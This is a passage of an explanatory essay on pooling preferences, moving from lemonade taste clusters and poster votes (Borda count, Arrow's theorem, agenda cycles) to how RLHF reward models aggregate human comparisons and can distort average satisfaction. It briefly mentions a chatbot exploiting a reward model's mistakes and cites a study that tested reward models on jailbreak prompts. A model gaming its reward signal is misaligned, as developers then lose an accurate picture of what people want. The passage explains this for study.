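Charts of single features can also hide groups that differ a little in many ways. *The topography of multivariate normal mixtures* extends the rule to several features. Suppose two equally large groups are 1.5 standard deviations apart in how sweet, sour, fizzy and cold they want their lemonade, and that these preferences are unrelated within each group. Each of the four charts has a single hump, because 1.5 is less than 2. But the distance between the groups across all four features is 1.5 × √4, or 3. The drink halfway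 between them is the ideal of only about 64% as many people as the drink at either peak. A company that averaged each feature separately would choose that halfway drink and see no sign of the two peaks in its charts.

It is therefore better to compare each person's full set of ratings or choices. In cluster analysis, a computer program groups people whose ratings or choices are similar. Ghose, a marketing researcher, recommends mapping the results of taste tests to find groups that a company could target.

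In *Plant-Based Alternatives Need Not Be Inferior*, 152 people tasted cream cheeses made from dairy or from plants. Cluster analysis put 111 of them in a group that liked all the cheeses about equally, with average scores between 6.5 and 6.7. The other 41 gave the dairy cheeses averages of 7.1 to 7.3 and the plant-based ones only 3.3 to 5.1. Pooling everyone's scores gives the dairy cheeses an average of about 6.8 and the plant-based ones roughly 6, a mild preference for dairy that neither group had. A manufacturer looking only at the overall averages might spend years improving a cheese that nearly three-quarters of people already liked about as much as dairy.

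### Groups that are not there

A clustering program told to find two groups will usually find two, even if the population isn't divided. Suppose the town is a single group whose ideal sweetness levels form a bell curve around 5, with a standard deviation of 2. The program will split the curve down the middle and report one group that wants about 3.4 on average and another that wants about 6.6. Someone could then name the groups and design a lemonade for each, although 5 is more popular than either 3.4 or 6.6.

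A significance test on the same answers won't reveal the mistake, because the program formed the groups to differ on those answers. The cream cheese study therefore calls for some caution, since it reports a highly significant preference for dairy among the 41 people whom the program had grouped by their ratings. The gap of two points or more is large enough that the group may well be real, but testing new tasters would provide better evidence than the p-value.

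The same applies to *Conceptualizing a Product with the Food-Related Lifestyle Instrument*, which divided drinkers of mezcal, a Mexican spirit, into four groups by their scores on ten scales. The groups differed significantly on all ten, and a second procedure assigned 88% of people to the right group. This shows that the groups are easy to tell apart by their scores, but the same would be true of groups made by dividing up one continuous range of tastes.

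A company can check its groups by writing down a simple rule for sorting people, such as whether they prefer a tart sample to a sweet one, and applying it to people whose answers weren't used to find the groups. It then needs to ask them about something the rule didn't use. Showing that the supposed tart group also likes another tart drink isn't enough, because that would also happen if a town's tastes formed a single range.

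A better test is to have the new people taste the compromise alongside the drinks designed for each group. If tastes form one group, the compromise should get the highest average marks. It may also win if there are two groups with broad tastes, in which case the company can safely make one drink even though the groups exist. If it gets lower marks than both other drinks, averaging was a mistake.

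People planning a product often guess at groups by sorting the public according to age or income. Komar and Melamid did this when they planned separate paintings for different income groups. Melamid told The Nation that finding the same favourites in every group had shocked him. He took it as a sign that America was "really a united society", unlike Russia, which he thought had several consensuses. The artists were right to check first, since the paintings for each income group would all have been much the same blue landscape.

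But their check could only find groups that differed by income, education or another trait they compared. The four groups of mezcal drinkers showed no significant differences in gender or age, so a company that compared drinkers only by those traits would have missed them. In the American poll, 25% preferred modern art to traditional art and 30% preferred "different-looking" pictures to realistic ones. If these were mostly the same people, spread across every income level, they could have been a sizeable group with its own taste, and the same answers would still have won at every income level.

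## Letting people vote on finished works

Residents voting on finished posters can see beforehand that the figures ignore one another, or that a pale yellow night looks washed out. They also judge each poster as a whole, so under most voting rules a poster cannot win if the ballot includes another that every voter prefers to it.

Two familiar rules show why. If everyone prefers Bridge to Skyline, Skyline is nobody's favourite, so it gets no votes when each resident names one poster. Under the Borda count, Bridge gets at least one more point than Skyline from every resident. In *Review of Paradoxes Afflicting Various Voting Procedures*, Felsenthal (2010) examines 17 rules and finds that 14 can never elect an option that everyone ranks below another. Felsenthal calls electing such an option a "cardinal sin" and rejects any rule that allows it, however rarely it happens. The crowded poster that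 Ana, Ben and Cleo all ranked last won because they voted on its parts instead of whole posters.

Two of the three exceptions are in common use. One is approval voting, in which people vote for every option they find acceptable. If all the residents approve of both Bridge and Skyline, the two posters tie, and a coin toss could pick Skyline. The other is a knock-out, in which the winner of each two-way vote faces the next option. Parliaments often vote this way on rival versions of a bill. *Paradoxes of voting* (Fishburn, 1974) lists the knock-out problem among five voting paradoxes. An example in *Complexities of Majority Voting* (Miller, 2015) has only three voters and four options, which are posters here.

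| Resident | First | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Carnival | Bridge | Market | Skyline |
| Ben | Bridge | Market | Skyline | Carnival |
| Cleo | Market | Skyline | Carnival | Bridge |

Suppose the council starts with Market against Bridge. Bridge wins 2–1, then loses 2–1 to Carnival, which loses 2–1 to Skyline. Skyline wins, although all three residents prefer Market to it. A Borda count on the same rankings puts Market first with six points and Skyline last with three.

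Even the safer rules don't help if the designer brings four poor posters, because one of them will still win. Voting on finished works is also expensive. A council can afford to commission four posters, but few publishers would pay for four novels and print only one.

### Cycles and Arrow's theorem

The knock-out went wrong because the majorities formed a cycle. Even without Skyline, Carnival beats Bridge, Bridge beats Market, and Market beats Carnival. Each resident's ranking is consistent, but a different pair of residents makes up each majority, so whichever poster the council picks, two of the three residents prefer the same alternative. The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem in 1785.

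Kenneth Arrow asked whether any rule for combining rankings could avoid such trouble. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out five conditions that he thought a rule might have to meet:

- It works for any rankings people might submit.
- It ranks the options from best to worst for the group, perhaps with ties, and never produces a cycle.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
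- There is no dictator, meaning a person whose preference between two options always becomes the group's preference.
- The group's ranking of any two options depends only on how people rank those two. This is called independence of irrelevant alternatives.

Arrow proved that no voting rule can meet all five conditions when there are three or more options. Comparing posters two at a time can break the second condition, that the group's ranking be consistent, as the cycle shows. The Borda count breaks the last, that the group's ranking of two posters depend only on how each voter ranks those two.

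The theorem is about what a rule can guarantee for every possible set of rankings, and many sets cause no trouble. It doesn't imply that the winning poster will be bad. In the cycle of three posters, whichever one wins is somebody's favourite and somebody else's second choice. Some people have still drawn gloomier conclusions from the theorem, including that government by the will of the people is an incoherent idea.

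Arrow's theorem also doesn't imply that all rules are equally good. Letting one resident decide everything breaks one of the conditions and the Borda count breaks another, but most towns would readily choose the Borda count. Arrow described the conditions as value judgments and recognized that a group may not always want to meet them all.

Cycles become more likely as the number of options grows. Miller reports that if a very large number of people ranked the options at random, the chance that no option beats all the others would be about 9% with three options, 50% with eleven and 85% with fifty. This is close to a worst case, because real opinions are not random, and even a slight tendency towards single-peaked preferences makes cycles much rarer. Researchers have found very few clear cycles in real votes, though they seldom have the full rankings needed to detect them. A company comparing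 fifty package designs has more reason to check for cycles than a council choosing among four posters, which probably has little to worry about.

### A winner that nobody ranks first

Independence is the most disputed of Arrow's conditions. The usual argument for it is that it prevents spoilers. *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* (Maskin, 2024) gives an example inspired by the 2016 Republican primaries. Suppose 40% of voters rank Trump first, then Kasich, then Rubio; 35% rank Kasich first, then Trump, then Rubio; and 25% rank Rubio first, then Kasich, then Trump. If each voter votes only for their first choice, Trump wins with 40%, although 60% prefer Kasich to Trump. Without Rubio in the race, his supporters would have voted for Kasich.

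Under the Borda count, an option with no chance of winning can affect the result even if nobody ranks it first. Suppose 100 residents rank five posters, called R, G, X, Y and B.

| Residents | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | R | G | X | Y | B |
| 49 | B | G | X | Y | R |

With five posters on the ballot, a first place is worth four Borda points.

| Poster | Points from the 51 | Points from the 49 | Total |
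|---|---|---|---|
| G | 153 | 147 | 300 |
| R | 204 | 0 | 204 |
| X | 102 | 98 | 200 |
| B | 0 | 196 | 196 |
| Y | 51 | 49 | 100 |

G wins easily, although nobody ranks it first and a majority prefers R. R would win if the residents each named a favourite or compared the posters two at a time.

If the council drops X and Y before the vote and nobody changes their mind about the other three posters, a first place is worth two points and a second place one. R gets 102 points, G gets 100 and B gets 98, so R wins. X and Y could never have won, because all 100 residents prefer G to both, but their presence decided the result. Just one of them would have been enough, since G beats R by 200 points to 153 with X on the ballot and Y gone. A council member who likes G could therefore help it win by adding a slightly duller version of it to the shortlist.

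Voters can also change the result by misreporting their rankings. If R's 51 supporters see that G is the main threat and move it to last place, X wins with 251 points, although everyone prefers G to X. The protection against a winner that everyone likes less than another poster therefore depends on people voting honestly. But if R's supporters instead reverse the three middle posters and vote R, Y, X, G, B, then R wins with 204 points and Y comes second with 202.

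When critics raised this problem, Borda is said to have replied indignantly that his scheme was for honest people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two medieval thinkers who had proposed the same method, Ramon Lull and Nicholas of Cusa, recommended that voters first swear to tell the truth.

### How much people like the winner

The rankings don't show whether people love G or barely tolerate it. Here are two sets of marks out of ten that would produce the same ballots.

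| | Favourite | G | X | Y | Last choice | Average for G | Average for R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People love G | 10 | 9 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 9 | 5.6 |
| People tolerate G | 10 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5.6 |

If people love G, replacing it with R would give 51 residents one extra mark each and take eight marks away from each of the other 49. If they only tolerate G, choosing it gives the town a poster nobody wants, when it could have had one that 51 people love. The Borda count picks G in both cases and majority voting picks R in both, so each method picks the poster with the lower average mark in one of the two cases. AI developers who train models on people's comparisons risk a similar loss, and researchers call the worst-case size of that loss "distortion".

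Maskin argues that rankings do contain a clue about how strongly people feel. If someone ranks a third poster between two others, that person's preference between those two is probably stronger than if the third poster came above or below both. Maskin proves this on average for an observer who has no prior information to tell the options apart. He proposes weakening independence so that the group's ranking of two options may also depend on how many others each person places between them. The Borda count is the only rule that meets both this weaker condition and several other conditions that nearly every standard rule satisfies. In *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*, Gendler (2024) finds that some other rules also meet the weaker condition when there are three candidates.

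By this reasoning, G is probably well liked, because everyone ranks it just below their favourite, with two posters between it and their last choice. But the argument depends on knowing nothing about the posters in advance. If a council member added X and Y because they were dull copies of G, the fact that they rank between G and the last choice is very weak evidence of how much people like G.

The council could ask residents to grade the posters instead of ranking them. This avoids Arrow's theorem, which applies only to rules that combine rankings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that if an odd number of people grade the options, ranking them by their median grade meets versions of all five conditions adapted to grades. Dropping X and Y doesn't change the grades for R and G, as long as residents don't grade the posters relative to one another.

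Avoiding the theorem doesn't settle which poster should win. R's median mark is 10 in both cases, because 51 of the 100 people give it a 10, so R wins on the median even when everyone loves G. On the average, G wins when people love it and R wins when they don't. Approval voting picks the same winners as the average here. If residents approve of any poster they would give at least a six, G gets 100 approvals in the first case and none in the second, while R gets 51 in both.

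But if residents don't share a standard for their marks, the marks may contain no more usable information than rankings, and in that case a result similar to Arrow's applies. The economist Amartya Sen showed that measuring how strongly each person feels doesn't avoid the problem unless those strengths can also be compared between people. Arrow doubted that they could, writing that it "seems to make no sense" to add one person's utility, or satisfaction, to another's.

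Maskin points out that claims about strength of preference are hard to check. If a resident claims to prefer R to G, the council can offer both and see which one they take, but there is no similar test for whether they like R twice as much. Economists can measure something like strength of preference by offering people gambles, but people's choices between gambles also reflect how they feel about risk. Residents also have a reason to exaggerate when they give marks. With only two posters, a resident gains nothing by lying about which they prefer, but can gain by giving their favourite a ten and the other a zero.

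These are serious problems for anyone who needs precise comparisons, but the council only needs to tell a nine from a four. If nearly everyone calls G "good", or nearly everyone calls it "poor", small differences in what they mean by those words hardly matter. Arrow seems to have become more open to this approach. In a 2012 interview he said his theorem does not cover the possibility of voters sorting options into three or four classes, from very good to bad.

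### Improving a design by repeated votes

A designer might also try to improve a single poster by changing it, asking residents to choose between the old and new versions, keeping the winner, and repeating the process. A series of such votes can end with a version that everyone likes less than the original, even though a majority supported each change that was kept.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo have agreed on a subject and now care only about brightness and lettering size, each on a scale from 0 to 100. Ana's ideal is brightness 40 and lettering size 40, Ben's is 60 and 40, and Cleo's is 50 and 60. Each prefers whichever version is closer to their ideal. The last three columns show the straight-line distance from each version to each person's ideal on a graph with brightness and lettering size as its axes.

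| Version | Brightness | Lettering | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50 | 47 | 12.2 | 12.2 | 13.0 |
| First revision | 50 | 34 | 11.7 | 11.7 | 26.0 |
| Second revision | 30 | 44 | 10.8 | 30.3 | 25.6 |
| Third revision | 74 | 66 | 42.8 | 29.5 | 24.7 |

Each revision beats the version before it 2–1, yet all three people much prefer the original to the third revision. The votes record who gained and who lost, but not by how much. Each revision moves the work less than one point closer to two people's ideals but much further from the third person's, by 13 points in the first vote, about 19 in the second and 32 in the third.

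McKelvey (1976) proved in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* that when people judge designs by distance in this way, a chain of majority votes can lead from any design to any other, unless some design can survive a vote against every other. With one feature, the median voter's favourite is such a design, but with two or more, one almost never exists. On a map of two features, it would have to lie on every line that has no more than half of the voters' ideals on either side. In *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, McKelvey (1979) extended the result to much more general preferences and noted that the votes could reach "even Pareto dominated points", meaning designs that everyone considers worse than some other design.

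McKelvey's theorem shows that such a chain exists, not that ordinary voting is likely to follow it. *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* (Feld, Grofman and Miller, 1989) points out that anyone who wanted to lead voters along it would have to know all their preferences. The voters would also have to support new versions they only barely preferred.

To measure how far votes can move the design, Feld and colleagues use the yolk, the smallest circle that touches every line dividing the voters in half in this way. A single vote can move the design further from the yolk's centre by at most twice the yolk's radius. For Ana, Ben and Cleo the radius is about 6, so each vote can move the poster at most about 12 points further out. Feld and colleagues expect the yolk to be small compared with the spread of people's ideals, especially when there are many voters.

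Moving far from the centre also takes increasingly large jumps. In the example, the three revisions move the poster by 13, 22 and 49 points. If the designer makes only small changes, the poster can still move inwards easily, but moving outwards becomes harder the further out it is. In one calculation by Feld and colleagues, the yolk has a radius of 1 and no change can be larger than 6. A design 10 units from the centre can then move outwards less than a third as far in one vote as it could without that limit.

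So a designer who makes small changes in good faith will probably end up with something fairly central. The risk is greater if the designer makes large changes or has a particular result in mind. A simple precaution is to finish with a vote between the final version and the original. English-speaking parliaments normally do something similar by voting on the status quo last, so a proposal can pass only if a majority prefers it to the status quo. The third revision would lose to the original 3–0, and the second would lose 2–1. The first would win 2–1, even though it is twice as far from Cleo's ideal as the original.

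## Fitting a reward model to pooled human ratings

People can vote only on works that already exist, and a chatbot writes a new answer to each question, so its developers can't hold a vote on every answer. Instead, they ask people to judge a sample of answers, train a reward model to predict how people would judge other answers, and train the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

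### From choices to scores

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual steps. Developers start with a language model that has learned to predict text and train it further on good example answers. They then collect pairs of answers to the same question and ask a rater to pick the better one in each pair, which is much easier than writing an ideal answer. In one real comparison, someone had asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered Jacob Zuma. The rater preferred the other model's answer, which named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that this might have changed.

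The reward model is usually a language model whose last layer developers have replaced with one that outputs a single number, the score. To connect scores with choices, they use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952:

chance that a rater picks A over B = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B)))

If two answers have the same score, the chance is 50%. A lead of one point makes it 73%, two points 88% and three points 95%. Developers adjust the reward model until the formula makes the raters' actual choices as likely as possible.

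Adding ten to every score would leave all these chances the same, so a score shows only how an answer compares with others. Even if raters wanted none of the answers they saw, some answers would still score higher than others.

In the last step, developers train the chatbot to maximize

average score − *τ* × distance from the starting model

The distance (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how much the chatbot's mix of answers has changed. The penalty, scaled by *τ*, discourages the chatbot from exploiting the reward model's mistakes. If this training worked perfectly, it would multiply the starting probability of each answer by exp(score/*τ*) and rescale the results to add up to 1. If *τ* is 0.1 and one answer scores 0.1 points higher than another, the ratio of the first answer's probability to the second's would become about 2.7 times what it was. Some developers skip the separate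 reward model and train the chatbot directly on the comparisons, a method called direct preference optimization. In theory, it pools people's choices in the same way.

### What pooling does to disagreement

Suppose half the raters always choose a short answer over a long one, and the other half always choose the long one. Each answer wins 50% of the comparisons, so the reward model gives them equal scores. It would also do so if no rater cared about length and each chose at random. The developer can't tell whether the raters are divided or indifferent, because the pooled data don't include who made each choice.

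Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this kind of missing information hidden context. It includes anything that affects raters' choices but isn't given to the reward model, such as who the raters are or what instructions they had. The researchers imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users lose one point of satisfaction when an answer mentions the grants, and the other 20% gain ten. Mentioning the grants raises average satisfaction by 1.2 points, but 80% of comparisons favor the answer that leaves them out, so the reward model gives that answer a higher score.

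With three options, pooling can give the majority's favorite the highest score, although people often expect the middle option to win. Suppose 60% of raters like short answers best, then medium, then long, and 40% have the opposite order. If raters compare every pair equally often, the best-fitting scores are about 0.27 for short, 0 for medium and −0.27 for long.

| Comparison | Raters who pick the first | Chance according to the scores |
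|---|---|---|
| Short against medium | 60% | 57% |
| Medium against long | 60% | 57% |
| Short against long | 60% | 63% |

The majority's favorite scores highest, and the other 40% get their last choice. The scores can't match all three comparisons, because if short leads medium and medium leads long, short must lead long by more than either of those leads. But they do match the totals. Short wins 120 of every 200 comparisons, and the scores predict 57 wins against medium and 63 against long, which also add up to 120.

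In general, the fitted scores rank answers by how many comparisons they win against the same field. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace this result to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. At the best fit, each answer's predicted wins equal its actual wins. A higher score means more predicted wins, and therefore more actual wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the scores follow the order of the Borda count when all pairs are compared equally often and the reward model can give any scores.

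In the election with posters R, G, X, Y and B, the reward model therefore puts G first, although it is nobody's favorite.

| Poster | Share of comparisons won | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|
| G | 75% | 0.91 |
| R | 51% | 0.03 |
| X | 50% | 0.00 |
| B | 49% | −0.03 |
| Y | 25% | −0.91 |

According to these scores, G should beat R 71% of the time, but it actually wins only 49%. As in the Borda count, G leads because of X and Y. If a chatbot initially suggested the five posters equally often, training it with *τ* = 1 would make it suggest G 42% of the time. With *τ* = 0.1, it would suggest G more than 99.9% of the time.

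Many developers first replace the raters' choices on each pair with the majority's choice, treating the minority's choices as errors. Halpern and colleagues point out that this changes the rule for ranking the options. The ranking then follows the Copeland rule, which orders options by how many others each one beats by a majority. R beats all four of the others, so it replaces the option that wins when every rater's choices are kept.

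The result also depends on how often raters see each answer. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) gives an example with two equally large groups and three answers, A, B and C, where A and B appear equally often. B ranks highest when C makes up 2% of the answers raters see, but A ranks highest when C makes up 4%. Collecting more comparisons in the same proportions would not help. Language models make this problem worse because they write the same answer in many slightly different ways, and each version can count as a separate answer that the others are compared against.

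### When the middle does win

A middle option can also rank first because some people like it best. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, three groups of equal size get the following satisfaction from summaries of different lengths.

| Group | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes long | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Likes short | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Slightly prefers medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

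Medium gets the highest score although its average is the lowest, which Shirali and colleagues call "mediocrity promotion". The effect is very small if raters make mistakes in the way the Bradley–Terry formula describes, because medium then beats each of the others only 50.3% of the time. If raters always picked the summary they got more from, medium would win two-thirds of the time.

This lowers average satisfaction, but a third of the people like the medium summary best, so it isn't a summary that nobody wants. A developer might reasonably prefer it anyway, because the short and long summaries each give two-thirds of the people no satisfaction.

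Halpern and colleagues explain that the Borda count can favor bland answers because it rewards answers that many people find acceptable over those that some love and others hate. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that this may be one reason some chatbots feel like "the safe average". But the case with a 60/40 split shows that pooling can also give the majority everything it asked for instead of pushing scores towards the middle.

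### How much average satisfaction pooling can cost

A town that loves G and one that barely tolerates it can produce the same rankings, but comparisons can sometimes tell them apart because raters make mistakes. Someone who gives two posters a ten and a nine will sometimes pick the one they like less, but will hardly ever do so when the marks are ten and one. Suppose raters' choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with the difference in scores equal to half the difference in marks. The two sets of marks from the election would then give the following results.

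| | How often G beats R | Top score | Average mark for G | Average mark for R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People love G | 67% | G | 9 | 5.6 |
| People tolerate G | 42% | R | 4 | 5.6 |

The reward model now ranks the poster with the higher average first in both cases. This works only if raters make fewer mistakes as the difference in satisfaction grows. If a rater picks carelessly, the developer can't use their mistakes to infer how large that difference is.

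Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how much average satisfaction a method can lose even if raters behave this way. They measure satisfaction from 0 to 1 and use a number, *β*, for how closely raters' choices follow it. When *β* is 5, a rater whose satisfaction would be 1 with one answer and 0 with another picks the better answer 99.3% of the time. A method's distortion is the best possible average satisfaction divided by the average the method achieves, in the worst case and with unlimited data, so a perfect method would have a distortion of 1.

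They prove that if each rater makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion lower than

(*β*/2) × (1 + e^−*β*) / (1 − e^−*β*)

or about 2.5 when *β* is 5. To see why, suppose one-fifth of the people get 1 from answer A and nothing from any other answer. The remaining four-fifths get 0.1 from every answer except A, which gives them nothing. A few people strongly prefer A and many slightly prefer the rest, and the two effects cancel out, so every comparison comes out 50–50. Nothing in the pooled data distinguishes A from the others. But A's average satisfaction is 0.20, while the others average 0.08. If there are many answers, a developer will almost certainly choose one of the others.

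In this example, the chosen answer gives nobody more than 0.1, while one person in five would have been delighted with A. So a loss of average satisfaction can mean choosing something that hardly anyone wants. But an answer with a low average can still be many people's favorite, as the Carnival poster was. Distortion also compares an answer only with the best one available, so if all the answers are terrible, a method can have a distortion of 1 and still produce something nobody wants.

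Gölz and colleagues prove that RLHF without a penalty for moving away from the starting model has distortion of at most the square of the formula above, or about 6.4 when *β* is 5. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) lowers this limit to twice the formula, or about 5.1, when raters produce whole rankings according to an extension of the Bradley–Terry model. For large *β*, RLHF's worst case is at least about twice as bad as the best that any method can guarantee. Nash learning achieves that best guarantee by looking for a mix of answers that no other permitted mix would beat in pairwise comparisons, rather than giving each answer a score.

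RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with *β* when the chatbot has to stay close to its starting model. Here is a version of the example with *β* at 5.

| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction of 97% of people | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| Satisfaction of 3% of people | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| Wins against C | 3.2% | 3.6% | |

Suppose C appears in the comparisons 200 times as often as A or B, perhaps because a different model wrote most of the answers that raters saw. Raters then hardly ever compare A with B directly, and B gets a higher score than A because it does slightly better against C. C has the highest score of all, but if the starting model almost never writes C and the penalty keeps it from learning to, training will favor B over A, even though B is worthless to 97% of people.

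Oko, Ulichney and colleagues (2026), in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, replied that the exponential loss is not inherent in RLHF. Nika Haghtalab is an author of both papers, so the reply is more of a refinement than a dispute. It analyses a version of RLHF that limits how extreme the scores can be, and traces the exponential loss to a mismatch between the answers that raters compare and those the starting model writes. If the two match, RLHF's distortion grows only in proportion to *β*, which no method can improve on by more than a constant factor. In one typical range of penalties, a mismatch multiplies the loss by roughly the logarithm of how much more common an answer is in one set than in the other. A plain-language summary of the reply describes the loss as relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

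Developers should have raters compare answers from the model they are about to train, rather than reuse comparisons of another model's answers. Even then, a guarantee about the average can hold while one group does badly. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) examines whether developers can get the best guarantee for each of several groups at once.

### Why it helps to know who chose what

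Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the reward model's scores rank answers by average satisfaction if people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer. This assumption is plausible when raters disagree at random about quality. It fails in the Pell Grants example, where opinions vary far more about one kind of answer than about others.

The developer can't check this from pooled comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that no method can always use them to rank answers correctly by average satisfaction, even with unlimited data. Shirali and colleagues extend the result to any model in which the chance of choosing an answer changes smoothly with satisfaction.

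Knowing which choices came from the same person, even without knowing who that person is, helps a developer tell whether the public is divided or indifferent about length. Someone who picks the short answer once will nearly always pick it again if the public is divided, but only half the time if everyone is indifferent. Shirali and colleagues use linked choices like these to estimate how much people disagree about a pair of answers, then approximately correct the training for that disagreement.

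They can recover the exact order if every type of person gives a choice on every pair. Their method uses only the pairs on which all the types agree. This works because someone who strongly dislikes an answer will hardly ever pick it, even by mistake, so unanimous choices reveal how strongly people feel. They also prove that with more than three types, any method that trains the chatbot directly on such data and recovers the right order must discard every comparison on which people disagree. Developers who don't want to waste that data can train a separate reward model for each type and average the scores, but then need to know each rater's type.

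### Scoring an answer above one that everyone prefers

All of these results concern average satisfaction. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) ask a more basic question, which is whether the reward model will score one answer above another when every rater prefers it. It will if the model can give each answer any score and raters compare all pairs equally often, because the scores then rank the answers in the same order as the Borda count.

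But a reward model has to score answers that no rater has seen, so it must use their features. Ge and colleagues study the simplest case. Each answer is a list of numbers, and the model scores it by a weighted sum of them, with the same weights for every answer. Each rater also ranks answers by a weighted sum of these numbers, but with their own weights. The developer knows every rater's full ranking and chooses the model's weights to minimize the total penalty for disagreeing with raters, counted over all pairs of answers. The penalty function must be convex, meaning that it never flattens out as a disagreement gets larger. The Bradley–Terry model and most common alternatives fit this description.

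Ge and colleagues prove that for every such penalty, there are answers and raters for which the fitted scores reverse a unanimous preference. Their proof uses six answers in three pairs of near-copies. In the version below, which has illustrative numbers, 60% of raters give the first feature a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 4. The other 40% give them weights of −1 and 0.

| Answer | First feature | Second feature | Rank for the 60% | Rank for the 40% | Fitted score |
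|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.53 |
| A2 | 1.9 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 0.51 |
| B1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 0.31 |
| B2 | 0.9 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 0.29 |
| C1 | −0.1 | 0.05 | 5 | 1 | −0.02 |
| C2 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 2 | 0.00 |

The fitted Bradley–Terry model ranks C2 above C1, although every rater prefers C1. The majority prefers C1 for its second feature, and the minority prefers it for its lower first feature. The best-fitting weights are about 0.22 on the first feature and 0.09 on the second. To rank C1 higher, the second weight would have to be more than twice the first, which would fit the other fourteen pairs worse.

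Here a unanimously worse answer does get a higher score, but both answers rank near the bottom of the list. The top-scoring answer, A1, is the favorite of 60% of raters, so the proof doesn't show that RLHF will steer a chatbot towards something nobody wants. The reversal would matter if the starting model wrote almost nothing but C1 and C2. With *τ* at 0.1, training would then make C2 about 19% more common relative to C1, and every rater would think the chatbot had got worse.

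Real reward models also end in a weighted sum, but of thousands of features. Liu and colleagues give 4,096 for the seven-billion-parameter version of the language model LLaMA. Developers usually adjust those features during training too, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to these models. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, note a small, easily corrected error in the proof. They also describe later work in which Hollender and Kraiczy show that somewhat more flexible formulas (polynomials of limited degree) can also reverse unanimous preferences, but that sufficiently balanced comparisons prevent this. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) reports that giving some comparisons more weight than others can prevent it too.

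Ge and colleagues also offer a rule that never reverses a unanimous preference in their setting. It fills the ranking one place at a time. Each place goes to the answer that wins the most majority contests, chosen from those that a weighted sum could put there without contradicting a unanimous preference. They present the rule as a way to think about the problem and don't claim that it would produce a better chatbot.

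Nasipuri and colleagues tested a different remedy on real raters' choices. Their method contradicted 16% fewer unanimous or majority preferences than an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit with a weighted sum. The figure combines both kinds of failure, so it doesn't show how often the ordinary fit contradicted a unanimous preference.

### Evidence from real and simulated raters

Siththaranjan and colleagues studied comparisons by real raters, published by the AI company Anthropic. Raters had picked the more helpful answer in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. The researchers trained reward models on each half and on both together, then tested the models on "jailbreaks", requests designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

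| Training data | Preferred the harmful answer to a jailbreak | Picked the more helpful answer to an ordinary request | Variation explained by the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful half | 52.4% | 72.6% | 0.89 |
| Harmless half | 3.7% | 49.5% | 0.77 |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% | 0.53 |

The last column comes from a modified reward model that estimates a range of scores for each answer. A lower number means that more of the variation comes from hidden context. The number falls sharply when the two halves are pooled, because the same answer can be both helpful and harmful. A second version of the modified model produced lower numbers but the same pattern. When the researchers scored answers by the low end of the second version's range, which penalizes disputed answers, the model preferred the harmful answer only 13.4% of the time.

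This is good evidence that pooling ratings can blur the distinction between two questions, but weaker evidence about pooling ratings from people with different tastes, because the researchers knew which instructions the raters had received and did not compare groups of raters.

Shirali and colleagues used real Pew Research Center survey answers, but had to estimate how satisfied each group was with each option. Changing how often each option appeared in comparisons could change the Borda order for 306 of 1,519 questions, and the winner for 136. On whether people would consider buying an electric car, the Borda winner was the second or third choice of Republicans, Democrats and everyone else, while the option with the highest average estimated satisfaction was the Republicans' favorite. The questions were about people's own plans and opinions, so nobody was choosing one answer for everyone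 to share.

They also ran an experiment with the language model Llama-3-8B and the Anthropic comparisons, replacing the original choices with those of three simulated types of rater, who liked long, short or medium-length text. A reward model trained the ordinary way, on the pooled choices, agreed with the true average satisfaction on 89.6% of test pairs. One trained only on unanimous choices agreed on 93.9%. Pooling therefore made the model somewhat less accurate here, but it was still usually right.

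Another simulation seems to show more serious damage. Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, simulated 60 raters who liked concise, detailed or technical answers. A pooled reward model correctly predicted 56.2% of the choices made by the group labelled the majority, and 41.2% and 40.3% of those made by the two minorities. The study started with three groups of 20, so it is unclear why one of them counts as a majority. Overall, the pooled model was right 46.9% of the time, which is worse than a coin toss. Separate reward models were right 67.9% of the time, but the pooled model was a very weak baseline.

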